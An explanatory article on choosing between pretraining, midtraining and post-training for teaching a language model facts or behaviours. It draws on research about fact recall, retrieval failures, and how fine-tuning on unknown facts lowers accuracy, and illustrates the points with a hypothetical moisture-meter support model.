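# Where to place information in a language model's training: pretraining, midtraining or post-training

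## Training stages and the choice between them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. The stages differ in what text they use, how much of it they use, and how they score the network's output.

A developer who wants to teach a model new facts or behaviour therefore has to choose a training stage. The usual advice is to teach facts in pretraining, the long first stage, and behaviour in post-training, the later and much shorter stages that turn the model into an assistant. This advice emerged in 2023 and is based on an idea about what each kind of training can change.

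### What goes into each stage and what comes out

Pretraining uses by far the most text. At each position in a document, training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and checkpoints for every stage of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, so the family's numbers are a convenient guide. Its pretraining mix held about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar sources. Some newer runs are several times larger. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports about 22 trillion tokens for the smaller models in its family.

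The result is a base model, which continues text and is not yet an assistant. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, notes that a base model given a question may produce an answer, more questions, or a comment that the question is important. All of these follow questions in ordinary writing.

Continued pretraining continues the same next-token training on new documents, often from a single domain. It can make a model fluent in a new field or language without making it helpful. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that its model was fluent in its target languages after this stage but still needed supervised fine-tuning to learn to follow requests, call tools and hold a conversation.

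A full switch to new documents also puts the model's general abilities at risk. Midtraining is safer because it mixes the specialised documents with general pretraining text. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, treat continued pretraining as the extreme case with no general text, so the two differ in degree. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, add that midtraining continues the learning-rate schedule of pretraining, while continued pretraining tends not to. A relatively small amount of midtraining can improve results substantially. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 23.5 on a set of mathematics benchmarks after pretraining and 59.8 after midtraining on 100 billion more tokens, less than 2% of the number used in pretraining.

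Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with the responses the model should give. The model learns to imitate the responses. In reinforcement learning (RL) the developer supplies prompts only, and the model writes its own answers. For Olmo 3 the model wrote a group of answers to each prompt, and the procedure then computed for each answer

A = r − (average r in the group),

where r is the answer's score. Answers with a positive A become more probable and answers with a negative A less so. A program checks mathematics against a reference answer and runs code against tests, while a second language model grades open-ended chat. If every answer in a group earns the same score, A is zero throughout and the group teaches nothing. RL therefore works on things the model already produces now and then. Goldberg makes the point about the reply "I don't know": a model that never writes it gives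 the scorer nothing to reward, and one way around this is to start with some SFT.

The table gives the amounts for Olmo 3, using the reasoning version of the model for the post-training rows.

| Stage | What goes in | Amount | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, papers, code | 5.5–5.9 trillion tokens | A base model with broad knowledge |
| Midtraining | Good general text plus mathematics, code, question-answer and instruction data | 100 billion tokens | A base model stronger in chosen skills |
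| Long-context extension | Long documents plus midtraining data | 50–100 billion tokens | A base model that can handle long inputs |
| SFT | Prompts with responses | About 2.3 million examples | An assistant that reasons before it answers |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of a better and a worse response | 200,000 pairs | An assistant that favours the better kind |
| RL | Prompts and a scoring method | About 105,000 prompts | An assistant with higher scores on the trained tasks |

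*Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a later model that reuses the recipe, puts the SFT row at 45.4 billion tokens. That model's non-reasoning version needed only 3.4 billion. The amount of data is a poor guide to effort, though. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took roughly 56 days, including about nine for post-training, and the team later ran RL for another 21 days to produce an improved version.

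### Stage and format are separate choices

Developers can and do choose the training stage separately from the format of the text. The two choices are easy to treat as one because pretraining text consists mostly of documents and SFT text mostly of chat turns.

Chat-like text can be used very early in training, and document-like text can be used very late. *FineInstructions* (2026) rewrote pretraining documents as pairs of instructions and answers, about 300 billion tokens in the larger of two sets, and pretrained models on them. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a second phase of pretraining in which question-answer pairs made up 30% of the data at first and 70% later. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught new facts to finished assistants as plain sentences, each wrapped as a user's message with no reply. In earlier attempts, training on the bare sentences badly damaged the models' ability to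 follow instructions, and using each sentence as the assistant's reply to a question did not work well either.

The same format can have different effects at different stages. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding question-answer pairs during pretraining improved a model's recall of held-out facts, but adding them during instruction tuning (SFT on instructions) did not. An experiment that moves a fact from pretraining documents to SFT chats changes both the stage and the format, so its result cannot show which mattered.

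Underneath, the two stages share a loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … it is

L = −Σₜ mₜ · log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the token that really came next. In pretraining the weight mₜ is 1 for every token. In SFT it is usually 1 for tokens in the assistant's response and 0 for tokens in the prompt, a practice called masking that *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) sets out in this form. The model still reads the prompt, but no term in the loss pushes it to predict the prompt's words. A fact that appears only in the user's question is thus something the model learns to respond to, and it gets no direct practice in stating it.

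By convention, SFT masks the prompt, so the loss is computed only on response tokens. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models with different weights on prompt and response tokens, covering 15 combinations of base model and dataset. The conventional setting gave the best average score in none of the 15, and full weight on all tokens, as in pretraining, gave the best in one. The best setting beat the conventional one by 6.55% on average, though some of that gain probably comes from picking the winner among 35 settings on the same benchmarks. Masking is also used outside SFT. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports a midtraining stage of about 100 billion tokens, all of it instructions and responses, with the loss on the responses only.

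### Facts, behaviours and rules

A hypothetical company sells the Tarn 4, a moisture meter for builders. It wants its support model to know that the Tarn 4 runs for nine hours on a charge. It also wants the model to say so when it doesn't have an answer, such as when a customer asks about a repair price the company has never published.

The battery life is a fact, a particular statement that the model either can or cannot produce when asked. Admitting ignorance is a behaviour, a pattern in how the model responds to prompts on many subjects. Training generalises when its effect carries over to prompts unlike the training text. If the model has seen only the sentence "The Tarn 4 runs for nine hours on a charge", the fact has generalised when the model can tell a builder that the meter will last an eight-hour shift, or can name the Tarn model that runs for nine hours. The behaviour has generalised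 when practice on repair prices also leads the model to admit that it does not know a delivery date. It has generalised too far if the model starts saying that it does not know the battery life.

Unlike politeness, whether admitting ignorance is right depends on what the particular model has learned. "I don't know" is an honest answer from a model whose training data never mentioned the Tarn 4, but a bad one from a model that has learned about it, so the same training example can be good for one model and harmful for the other.

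A rule of conduct involves both knowledge and behaviour. Suppose the company forbids its assistant to tell customers to open the battery case. A model might state this rule correctly and still tell a customer how to remove the screws, or it might have learned to follow the rule from examples without being able to state it. A developer therefore has to test both, by asking the model what the rule is and by setting up a conversation in which the rule applies.

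### Where the usual advice comes from

Two sources from spring 2023 did much to establish the advice. In April, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman gave a talk, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as holding a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on this graph. In this view, a fine-tuning example whose answer is in the graph teaches the model to give answers it has stored, while an example whose answer is missing teaches it to answer even without the relevant facts.

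A month later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* what became known as the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their term for the training that follows, teaches the model which format to use with users. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, with no RL. Human judges compared answers to 300 prompts and rated LIMA's as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and those of OpenAI's older DaVinci003 in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

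This is good evidence that a base model needs few examples to pick up the manner of an assistant, but much weaker evidence about facts, because the training examples weren't meant to teach any. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) similarly objects that LIMA and its successors mostly measured chat style, where cosmetic changes are enough, and left reasoning and new knowledge largely untested. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to isolate the superficial part of what alignment adds. That part was large, especially for safety and avoiding toxic language, but it did not account for everything alignment added.

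Part of the disagreement was over words such as "knowledge", which the hypothesis leaves undefined. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replaced these words with a quantity that can be estimated. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task with access to the model's weights. The program may contain training examples, a small set of weight changes or a prompt. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model makes many complex tasks simple. Their tasks covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, and on some of them a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. Reaching the best scores with a model that had only been pretrained could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes,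 and post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude.

So adaptation often adds little information. But the Tarn 4 meter's whole specification sheet would also fit into a few kilobytes, so we can't decide from this alone at which training stage to teach a model the meter's battery life.

The division of labour is still the standard description. *K2-Horizon*, from November 2026, credits pretraining with most of the model's knowledge and post-training with sharpening that knowledge in selected domains. As a guide to where to place information, however, the division is a hypothesis. Researchers have since tested both halves of it, and some of their results contradict it.

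### Two failures with one name

Much of the case for keeping facts out of fine-tuning concerns hallucination, in which a model gives false statements as answers. The word covers two different failures. In the first, the model loses a fact it had learned, or at least the ability to produce it. For example, the support model may have learned before fine-tuning that the older Tarn 3 runs for six hours, but afterwards give the figure as eight. In the second, the model invents an answer when it should have responded that it had none. This happens if a customer asks what the Tarn 4 weighs, which no training text mentioned, and the model replies "310 grams".

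Schulman's argument is about invention. The best-known experiment on the subject mostly measures loss. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and then put separate questions to it, which it had to answer from what it already knew. They use falling accuracy on those questions as their proxy for hallucination. They cite the conjecture that fine-tuning teaches a model to make things up as their motivation, but a fall in accuracy does not show whether the model has become readier to guess when it knows nothing. (Schulman's own division of hallucinations runs along another line, between a model that carries on a pattern without voicing its doubts and one that simply guesses wrong.)

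The remedies differ as well. Replay, which mixes data from an earlier stage into later training, is meant to protect facts like the Tarn 3's six hours. It cannot help with the Tarn 4's weight, so the developer must either supply the figure or teach the model to say it does not have one.

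## How pretraining stores a fact and makes it usable

The advice to teach facts in pretraining depends on the model storing them in its weights in a form that later prompts can retrieve. It often does, but it can also memorise a sentence perfectly and still fail to answer a question about it. Whether it can answer depends largely on how often, and in how many forms, the fact appears in training.

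### How a model recalls a fact

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token of the text and updates these vectors layer by layer. If x is the vector at one position, a layer computes

x_new = x + a + m.

The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The term m comes from a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately:

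m = W₂ σ(W₁(x + a)),

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. This formula is why researchers describe feed-forward layers as a key-value store. The layer compares the incoming vector with each row of W₁, which acts as a key. Where the match is strong, it adds the corresponding column of W₂, the value. A vector that stands for "Tarn 4" can in this way pull out a vector that stands for "nine hours".

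Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Attention first gathers the name at its last token, "Music", because that is the only token in the name that can attend to all the others. Early feed-forward layers then add a broad set of associations to that token's vector. For "Iron Man", the words that GPT-2's vector most strongly expressed included Marvel, Stark and armor. Meanwhile, the relation, "is owned by", passes to the last position in the prompt. Attention at that position then picks out the attribute that fits the relation, "Apple".

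One test of this account blocked attention from the last position to chosen words and measured the probability of the right answer. In the middle and upper layers, blocking attention to the subject's name cut that probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35–45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers, so the relation reaches the last position before the information about the subject does. Attention extracted the attribute in about 70% of predictions, and the rest work some other way.

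Newer work supports the same outline but finds that recalling a fact can involve several layers, and that the type of layer varies between models. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can answer. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they replaced the vectors at her name in some layers with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates, and checked whether the model still answered "German". The smallest set averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, and the layers were often not consecutive. In roughly 80% of cases a second, deeper set was also enough, although it is unclear whether the models use these backups without intervention. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*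 (2025) reports that GPT-type models store facts mainly in early feed-forward layers, while Qwen-type models rely more on attention. "Key-value store" is still a fair description of what the network does with a fact, but it doesn't mean that each fact is stored in one place.

### Three phases of learning

A new network has none of this machinery, and it learns few individual facts until it has built some. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed this in *How do language models learn facts?*, using a transformer with eight layers and 44 million parameters (not counting embeddings), trained from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, company and location. For every biography, a program picked one sentence template per attribute, filled it in and shuffled the sentences. The program held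 back some templates for each person, so the model had to give, for example, James Frida Zhu's university in a sentence it had never seen about him.

Because the people are invented, there is an exact score for knowing nothing about any of them. A model that has learned only how common each value is gets, on average, a loss of

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the share of people with value v. With 200 equally common universities, for example, H would be log 200, or about 5.3. A lower loss means that the model has learned something about particular people.

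Training went through three phases. The model very quickly learned the general statistics, such as which universities exist and how common they are, and its loss fell to H. The loss then stayed there for a long time. The model started to connect individual people with their attributes only after this plateau.

The attention part of the recall circuit forms during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues showed this with a test they call attention patching. They saved copies of a reference model as it trained. Then they trained a new model from scratch with its attention patterns fixed to those of one saved copy, so it had to learn everything except where to attend. The new model learned faster with patterns from later in the plateau, and had no plateau with patterns from after it. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained network. Early in training, the model attends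 mostly to words like "studied at", which help it predict a typical university, and little to the name.

One proposed explanation for the delay is that corrections reach the right layers only once the model attends to the person's name. When the model predicts the wrong university for a person, the correction passes back through attention to the positions the model attended to. If those include the name, the correction reaches the feed-forward layers that process it, where it can strengthen the right association. Until the model learns to attend to the name, the correction spreads over irrelevant words.

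The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, possibly because the model has to train on several biographies of the same person before it can link the values to that person. With more people, each person's biographies appear less often. If the model needs about k biographies of each of N people and trains on B biographies per step, this takes roughly kN/B steps.

This also explains why uneven data helps. In the experiments, the i-th most common person appeared with a probability proportional to 1/i^α, so everyone was equally common at α = 0, and a larger α concentrated the data on fewer people. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. The common people appear often enough for the model to build the circuit, which it can then use for everyone else. Later in training, however, the rare people take longer to learn, and with a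 very large α the model overfits to the common ones. A schedule that began with a small group and then switched to the full population gave better results than a fixed distribution.

A small network trained only on biographies differs greatly from a commercial model, and training on ordinary text has no single identifiable plateau, but related effects appear at a larger scale. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that fact learning changes suddenly when the model's size or the share of fact-rich text in the mix crosses a threshold. How often a fact must appear to be learned follows a power law in model size. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), a fact's frequency in the pretraining data strongly predicted whether the model could recall it, from early checkpoints onwards.

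### A fact can be stored and still be out of reach

Zucchet and colleagues deliberately varied the wording of their biographies. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), from which they adapted the dataset, had shown what happens without that variation. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of these people. They then tested the models on the same kinds of question about the other half, whose biographies were in the pretraining data but whose questions were not used in fine-tuning.

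When each person had only one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model could reproduce its training text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name. A larger model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes over the data, did no better. Varying the biographies while keeping the same model and training settings changed the result completely.

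| Pretraining text about each person | Correct answers about people with no training questions |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |
| One biography, with questions and answers about half the people mixed in | 86.6% |

To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one fixed biography of each person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time at earlier points, but was nearly always right at the word just before the employer. The model had in effect learned that someone with this birthday, this birthplace and this degree works at Meta. That is enough to predict the next word of a text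 that never changes, but a question contains only the name. When the wording and order varied, the model could not rely on the preceding details in this way. It attached the facts to the name instead, and the classifiers could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had mentioned any of them. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) mathematically derives a similar benefit of varied text for a one-layer model.

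The last row of the table needs some caution. Questions made up 80% of the entries in that mixture, far more than in any ordinary pretraining corpus. The model first learned the answers from the questions and only then connected them with the biographies. Accuracy was 77.7% on more natural biographies written by a language model. Even so, mixing in questions gave most of the benefit of varied wording without rewriting the biographies.

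A later paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series (2024) estimates that models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model can store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined, so the problem was not a lack of capacity.

### Learning to retrieve, separately from learning the fact

Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that fine-tuning is often too late to fix this problem. Two newer studies suggest that the order of training matters more than the name of the stage.

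Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* by fine-tuning three pretrained models with around 3–4 billion parameters each. They trained some copies on biographies of 10,000 invented people and then on questions about half of them, and other copies on the same material shuffled together. Both groups learned the biographies, but the copies trained on the shuffled material scored over 38 percentage points higher on questions about the other half. Mixed training brought the model's internal vectors for a biography sentence and its matching question closer together, so the question led to the stored fact. When the questions came second, most of these pairs stayed apart.

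In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave a model varied practice before teaching it new facts. They trained one copy of Pythia-410M, a small pretrained model, on invented capitals in five forms, including questions, dialogue and "Capital of A: B". They trained another copy on the same capitals only as plain statements. Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all in the form "The capital of X is Y." Both completed that sentence correctly more than 99% of the time. With the prompt "- Capital of X:", which was not in either copy's training, the copy with varied practice was right 97.7% of the time and the other 0.0%. The statement-only copy's accuracy on this prompt stayed at zero even after four times as much training on the new capitals.

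Practice on currencies instead of true capitals gave 90.0% on the same test, and practice on capitals with deliberately wrong answers gave 63.9%, so the model had mostly learned how to respond to a form of request. The researchers also replaced a single internal vector, the one just before the answer, with the vector from a prompt that worked. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%, which confirmed that the model had stored the facts it had failed to retrieve.

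This revises the 2023 result, because a new fact need not appear in every form if the model has already been trained on other facts in those forms. Results improved much less on prompts that shared little wording with that training text, and "X capital:" reached only 22.7%. A stronger pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got 60.3% on the list prompt without the extra training, presumably because its pretraining had included plenty of similar text.

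Even the strongest models cannot directly recall some of the facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could produce it from the passage leading up to it in either of two tasks, and as known if the model could answer four separate questions about it, two of them reversed (asking for the subject instead of the object). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest models, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34%. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because storage required success on only one task while knowledge required all four answers. The gap was also much wider for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages and could recall 63.3% of those it had stored. For the most-read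 pages, it had stored 99.5% and could recall 84.6% of those.

Rephrasing the questions made no significant difference in any of the 13 models, so they largely avoided the failure that Jang and colleagues produced in a small model. The models still had trouble with rare facts and reversed questions. When allowed to reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, which would be hard to explain if the facts were missing.

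### Each exposure adds a little, and then fades

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) directly measured another advantage of facts that come up often. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and inserted passages about invented subjects into the normal data. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, either in the same words or in different words, with 100 training steps between appearances. After every step, they checked the probability that the model gave to the missing words in test sentences.

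The probability jumped after each exposure and then sank again. Recall built up because the next exposure arrived before the last gain had disappeared. If R is the share of the gain that remains, the loss between two times t₁ and t₂ after the last exposure was about

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁).

Most of the forgetting therefore comes early. The model loses as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 200 and 400. Identical copies gave bigger jumps than paraphrases, even on test sentences with new wording, but their gains usually faded faster, and the two ended about level. The difference in forgetting was small, and in the latest checkpoint it had vanished for reworded sentences. Compared with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, this one is therefore much weaker evidence that varied wording helps.

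If a fact is so rare that the gain from one exposure fades completely before the next, the gains never accumulate, however long training continues. Chang and colleagues call this limit on the time between exposures the learnability threshold. The threshold depends on the batch size, the number of texts the model processes before each update. With batches one-sixteenth the usual size, each exposure had a larger effect, but the estimated time until the gain was gone fell by a factor of dozens. This is relevant to fine-tuning, which normally uses small batches.

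More pretraining did not make the model better at picking up a new fact. It gained about as much from seeing one after 170 billion tokens as after 1.5 trillion, though a 7-billion-parameter model gained more than a 1-billion-parameter one. But a fact seen late in training has less time to fade. *Hubble* (2025) confirms this with passages that appeared 256 times. The model's memory of them peaked when the last copies had gone in and then declined. Models that saw inserted texts only early in training remembered them worse at the end than models that saw them late.

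### What this means for placing a fact

Putting the Tarn 4's manual into a pretraining corpus once would probably achieve very little. It would be one page among trillions of tokens, and the small gain from it would fade long before training ended. Pretraining works well for facts that are repeated across the web, because they appear in different wordings and orders, and often as questions with answers. The same corpus gives the model practice at retrieving facts of every kind.

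A small fine-tuning set usually repeats a fact only a few times and with little variety. It might contain a single question and answer about a device's battery life. Running through the set ten times adds exposures but no variety. Zucchet and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly damages facts the model already holds.

Fine-tuning can still teach a usable fact. The company could write the battery life into many different documents, or have a model do so, and mix in questions from the start instead of saving them for a final round. Zhang and colleagues got their improvement entirely in fine-tuning, by arranging the same data differently. A capable pretrained model has also been trained on questions and answers about other products' batteries, so it may need fewer examples about the Tarn 4's battery than a network trained from scratch.

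## What happens when fine-tuning examples contain unknown facts

A model can learn a new fact in fine-tuning, but it may lose old ones in the process. Gekhman and colleagues started this line of research in 2024 with a controlled experiment that fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google base model from 2023, on short questions and answers.

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions made from entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, the entry (Paris, located in, France) becomes "Where is Paris located?", with the answer "France". The researchers used 12 relations, including birthplace, spouse and record label, for training and the main test, and kept seven others for a second test. No subject appeared in both the training and test questions.

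The researchers used real facts, so they first had to find out which ones PaLM 2-S knew. Invented facts would have been easier to use, but the researchers worried that training on them would have different effects. Most new facts are about subjects the model has already encountered in training, unlike facts about an invented person or town. A false statement about a real subject, such as that Barack Obama was born in London, may overwrite an old fact instead of adding a new one.

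### Sorting facts by what the model can produce

One question put once is a poor test of knowledge, because a base model's answer can change with the rest of the prompt. Each prompt in the study began with four example questions and answers about the same relation, to show the model what kind of reply to give. For every question, the researchers made ten such prompts with randomly chosen examples. From each prompt they took one greedy answer, for which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, for which it picks tokens at random in line with their probabilities. (They set the temperature, which controls how far these random choices stray from the most probable ones, to 0.5.)

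The four categories below depend on G, the share of the 10 greedy answers that are correct, and S, the share of the 160 sampled answers that are correct.

| Category | Definition | A real question and its answer | What the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | G = 1 | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes every time |
| MaybeKnown | 0 < G < 1 | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Belmopan with some prompts, Punta Gorda with others |
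| WeaklyKnown | G = 0, S > 0 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
| Unknown | G = 0, S = 0 | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

About a third of the questions were Unknown. An answer had to match the reference exactly to count as correct, which is a strict standard. The researchers checked 100 answers that failed to match and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases, and 4 were either more specific or less specific than the reference.

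A fact counts as Unknown if the model never produces it in 170 attempts, but the model may still have stored it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from three newer models and trained a classifier to judge answers from the models' internal vectors. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The category still seems to have worked well enough for PaLM 2-S, because none of the fine-tuned models whose results the 2024 study broke down by category answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

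### Slow learning and late damage

The training sets differed in their share of Unknown facts, but each had 6,142 examples and the same balance of relations. Training lasted 50 epochs (complete passes over the data), by which point every model answered all its training questions correctly. The models usually scored best on a separate set of development questions after 5 to 10 epochs, which is when a developer using early stopping would end the training.

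The models learned the Unknown examples far more slowly than the Known ones (the other three categories together). By the early-stopping point, they had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. A model can already produce the answer to a Known example at least occasionally, but it has to form a new association to learn an Unknown one.

Test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown examples rose. But the total number of examples was fixed, so more Unknown examples also meant fewer Known ones, which might have caused the fall. To check, the researchers trained another model on each mixture with the Unknown examples removed and not replaced. At early stopping the two versions did almost equally well, so the Unknown examples had been nearly harmless up to then. By 50 epochs the models trained on the full mixtures were clearly worse, and the gap grew with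 the Unknown share. The models trained without Unknown examples lost very little accuracy over the same 50 epochs.

The damage was greatest when all 6,142 examples were Unknown. Test accuracy was 37.5% at early stopping and fell to 25.8% by 50 epochs. Over the same period, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on HighlyKnown questions, which PaLM 2-S had answered correctly with every prompt before fine-tuning, and from 52.9% to 36.6% on MaybeKnown questions.

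Overall accuracy looks low even for the best models because PaLM 2-S could not answer about half of the test questions before fine-tuning. A model that answered every HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown question correctly and no others would score about 49%.

### Estimating the loss

Gekhman and colleagues recorded test accuracy after every epoch for all the mixtures, along with the number of examples of each kind that the model had learned, or fitted, by then. They then fitted a linear regression to these records. If K is the number of Known examples that the model has fitted, U the number of Unknown ones, and D the size of the dataset, the result is

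accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K/D − 8.3 × U/D.

Fitting an Unknown example thus lowers accuracy slightly more than fitting a Known one raises it. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86).

Take a dataset that is half Known and half Unknown. If the model has fitted the whole Known half and none of the Unknown half, the estimate is

36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 ≈ 40.6%.

If it goes on to fit the Unknown half as well, this falls to

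36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 − 8.3 × 0.5 = 36.4%.

The measured figures for this mixture were 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% at 50 epochs. The formula's estimates are both about 2.4 points too low, but the estimated drop is almost exactly right. The formula does less well at the extreme, for a model that has fitted a dataset of only Unknown facts. It gives 28.6%, but the measured figure was 25.8%.

Models trained without Unknown examples for just as many epochs kept their accuracy, which shows that Unknown examples cause the loss of accuracy. The regression alone would be weak evidence of this, because models fit Unknown examples late, when they have also trained longer on everything else.

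The loss also reached the seven relations that were not in the training data. A model that had practised on questions such as where a place is located or who someone is married to became worse at saying who founded a company or wrote a book. The same regression for these relations gave

accuracy = 36.2 + 3.2 × K/D − 3.0 × U/D,

with an R² of 0.95. For the half-and-half dataset, this means a fall from 37.8% to 36.3%, so the effect is real but much smaller. The largest drop the researchers saw on these relations was about 6 points, against 14 on the main test.

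They took this spread as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers its knowledge does not support. Damage to parts of the network that many facts share would also explain the result. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and traced it mainly to interference between new facts and similar old ones.

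### Why half-known facts make good examples

HighlyKnown facts are not necessarily the best training examples, even if Unknown facts are the worst. The researchers trained a separate model on 6,142 examples from each category, and another on a mix of the categories in their natural proportions. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first at early stopping and then at 50 epochs.

| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
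|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

MaybeKnown examples gave the best overall result. Compared with HighlyKnown examples, they raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions by almost ten points and barely lowered it on HighlyKnown ones. The model had become better at producing answers that it already stored but did not reliably give. It had not simply memorised them during fine-tuning, because the test questions were about other facts.

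A likely reason is that the model already answers HighlyKnown questions correctly with any prompt, so it mostly learns the format from those examples. With a MaybeKnown example, the model can produce the right answer but sometimes gives a wrong one, as when it answered Belmopan instead of Punta Gorda, and training can strengthen whatever leads it to the right one. The study didn't test this mechanism. Its results do count against the strictest version of the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, because HighlyKnown examples should have been enough if fine-tuning taught only a style of answering.

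The natural mixture did as well as MaybeKnown examples with early stopping, so a dataset does not have to consist entirely of MaybeKnown facts to get the benefit. The mixture's performance fell more with longer training, presumably because it also contained WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found a similar pattern after sorting facts differently. They grouped facts by how often a model completed them correctly across 21 sentence templates, then fine-tuned it on 1,920 examples from one group at a time. Fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B on facts it had completed correctly 25–50% of the time gave an average score of 57.5%, compared with 53.9% for the best-known facts and 45.5% for facts it had never completed correctly. The order was the same for the 70-billion-parameter version.

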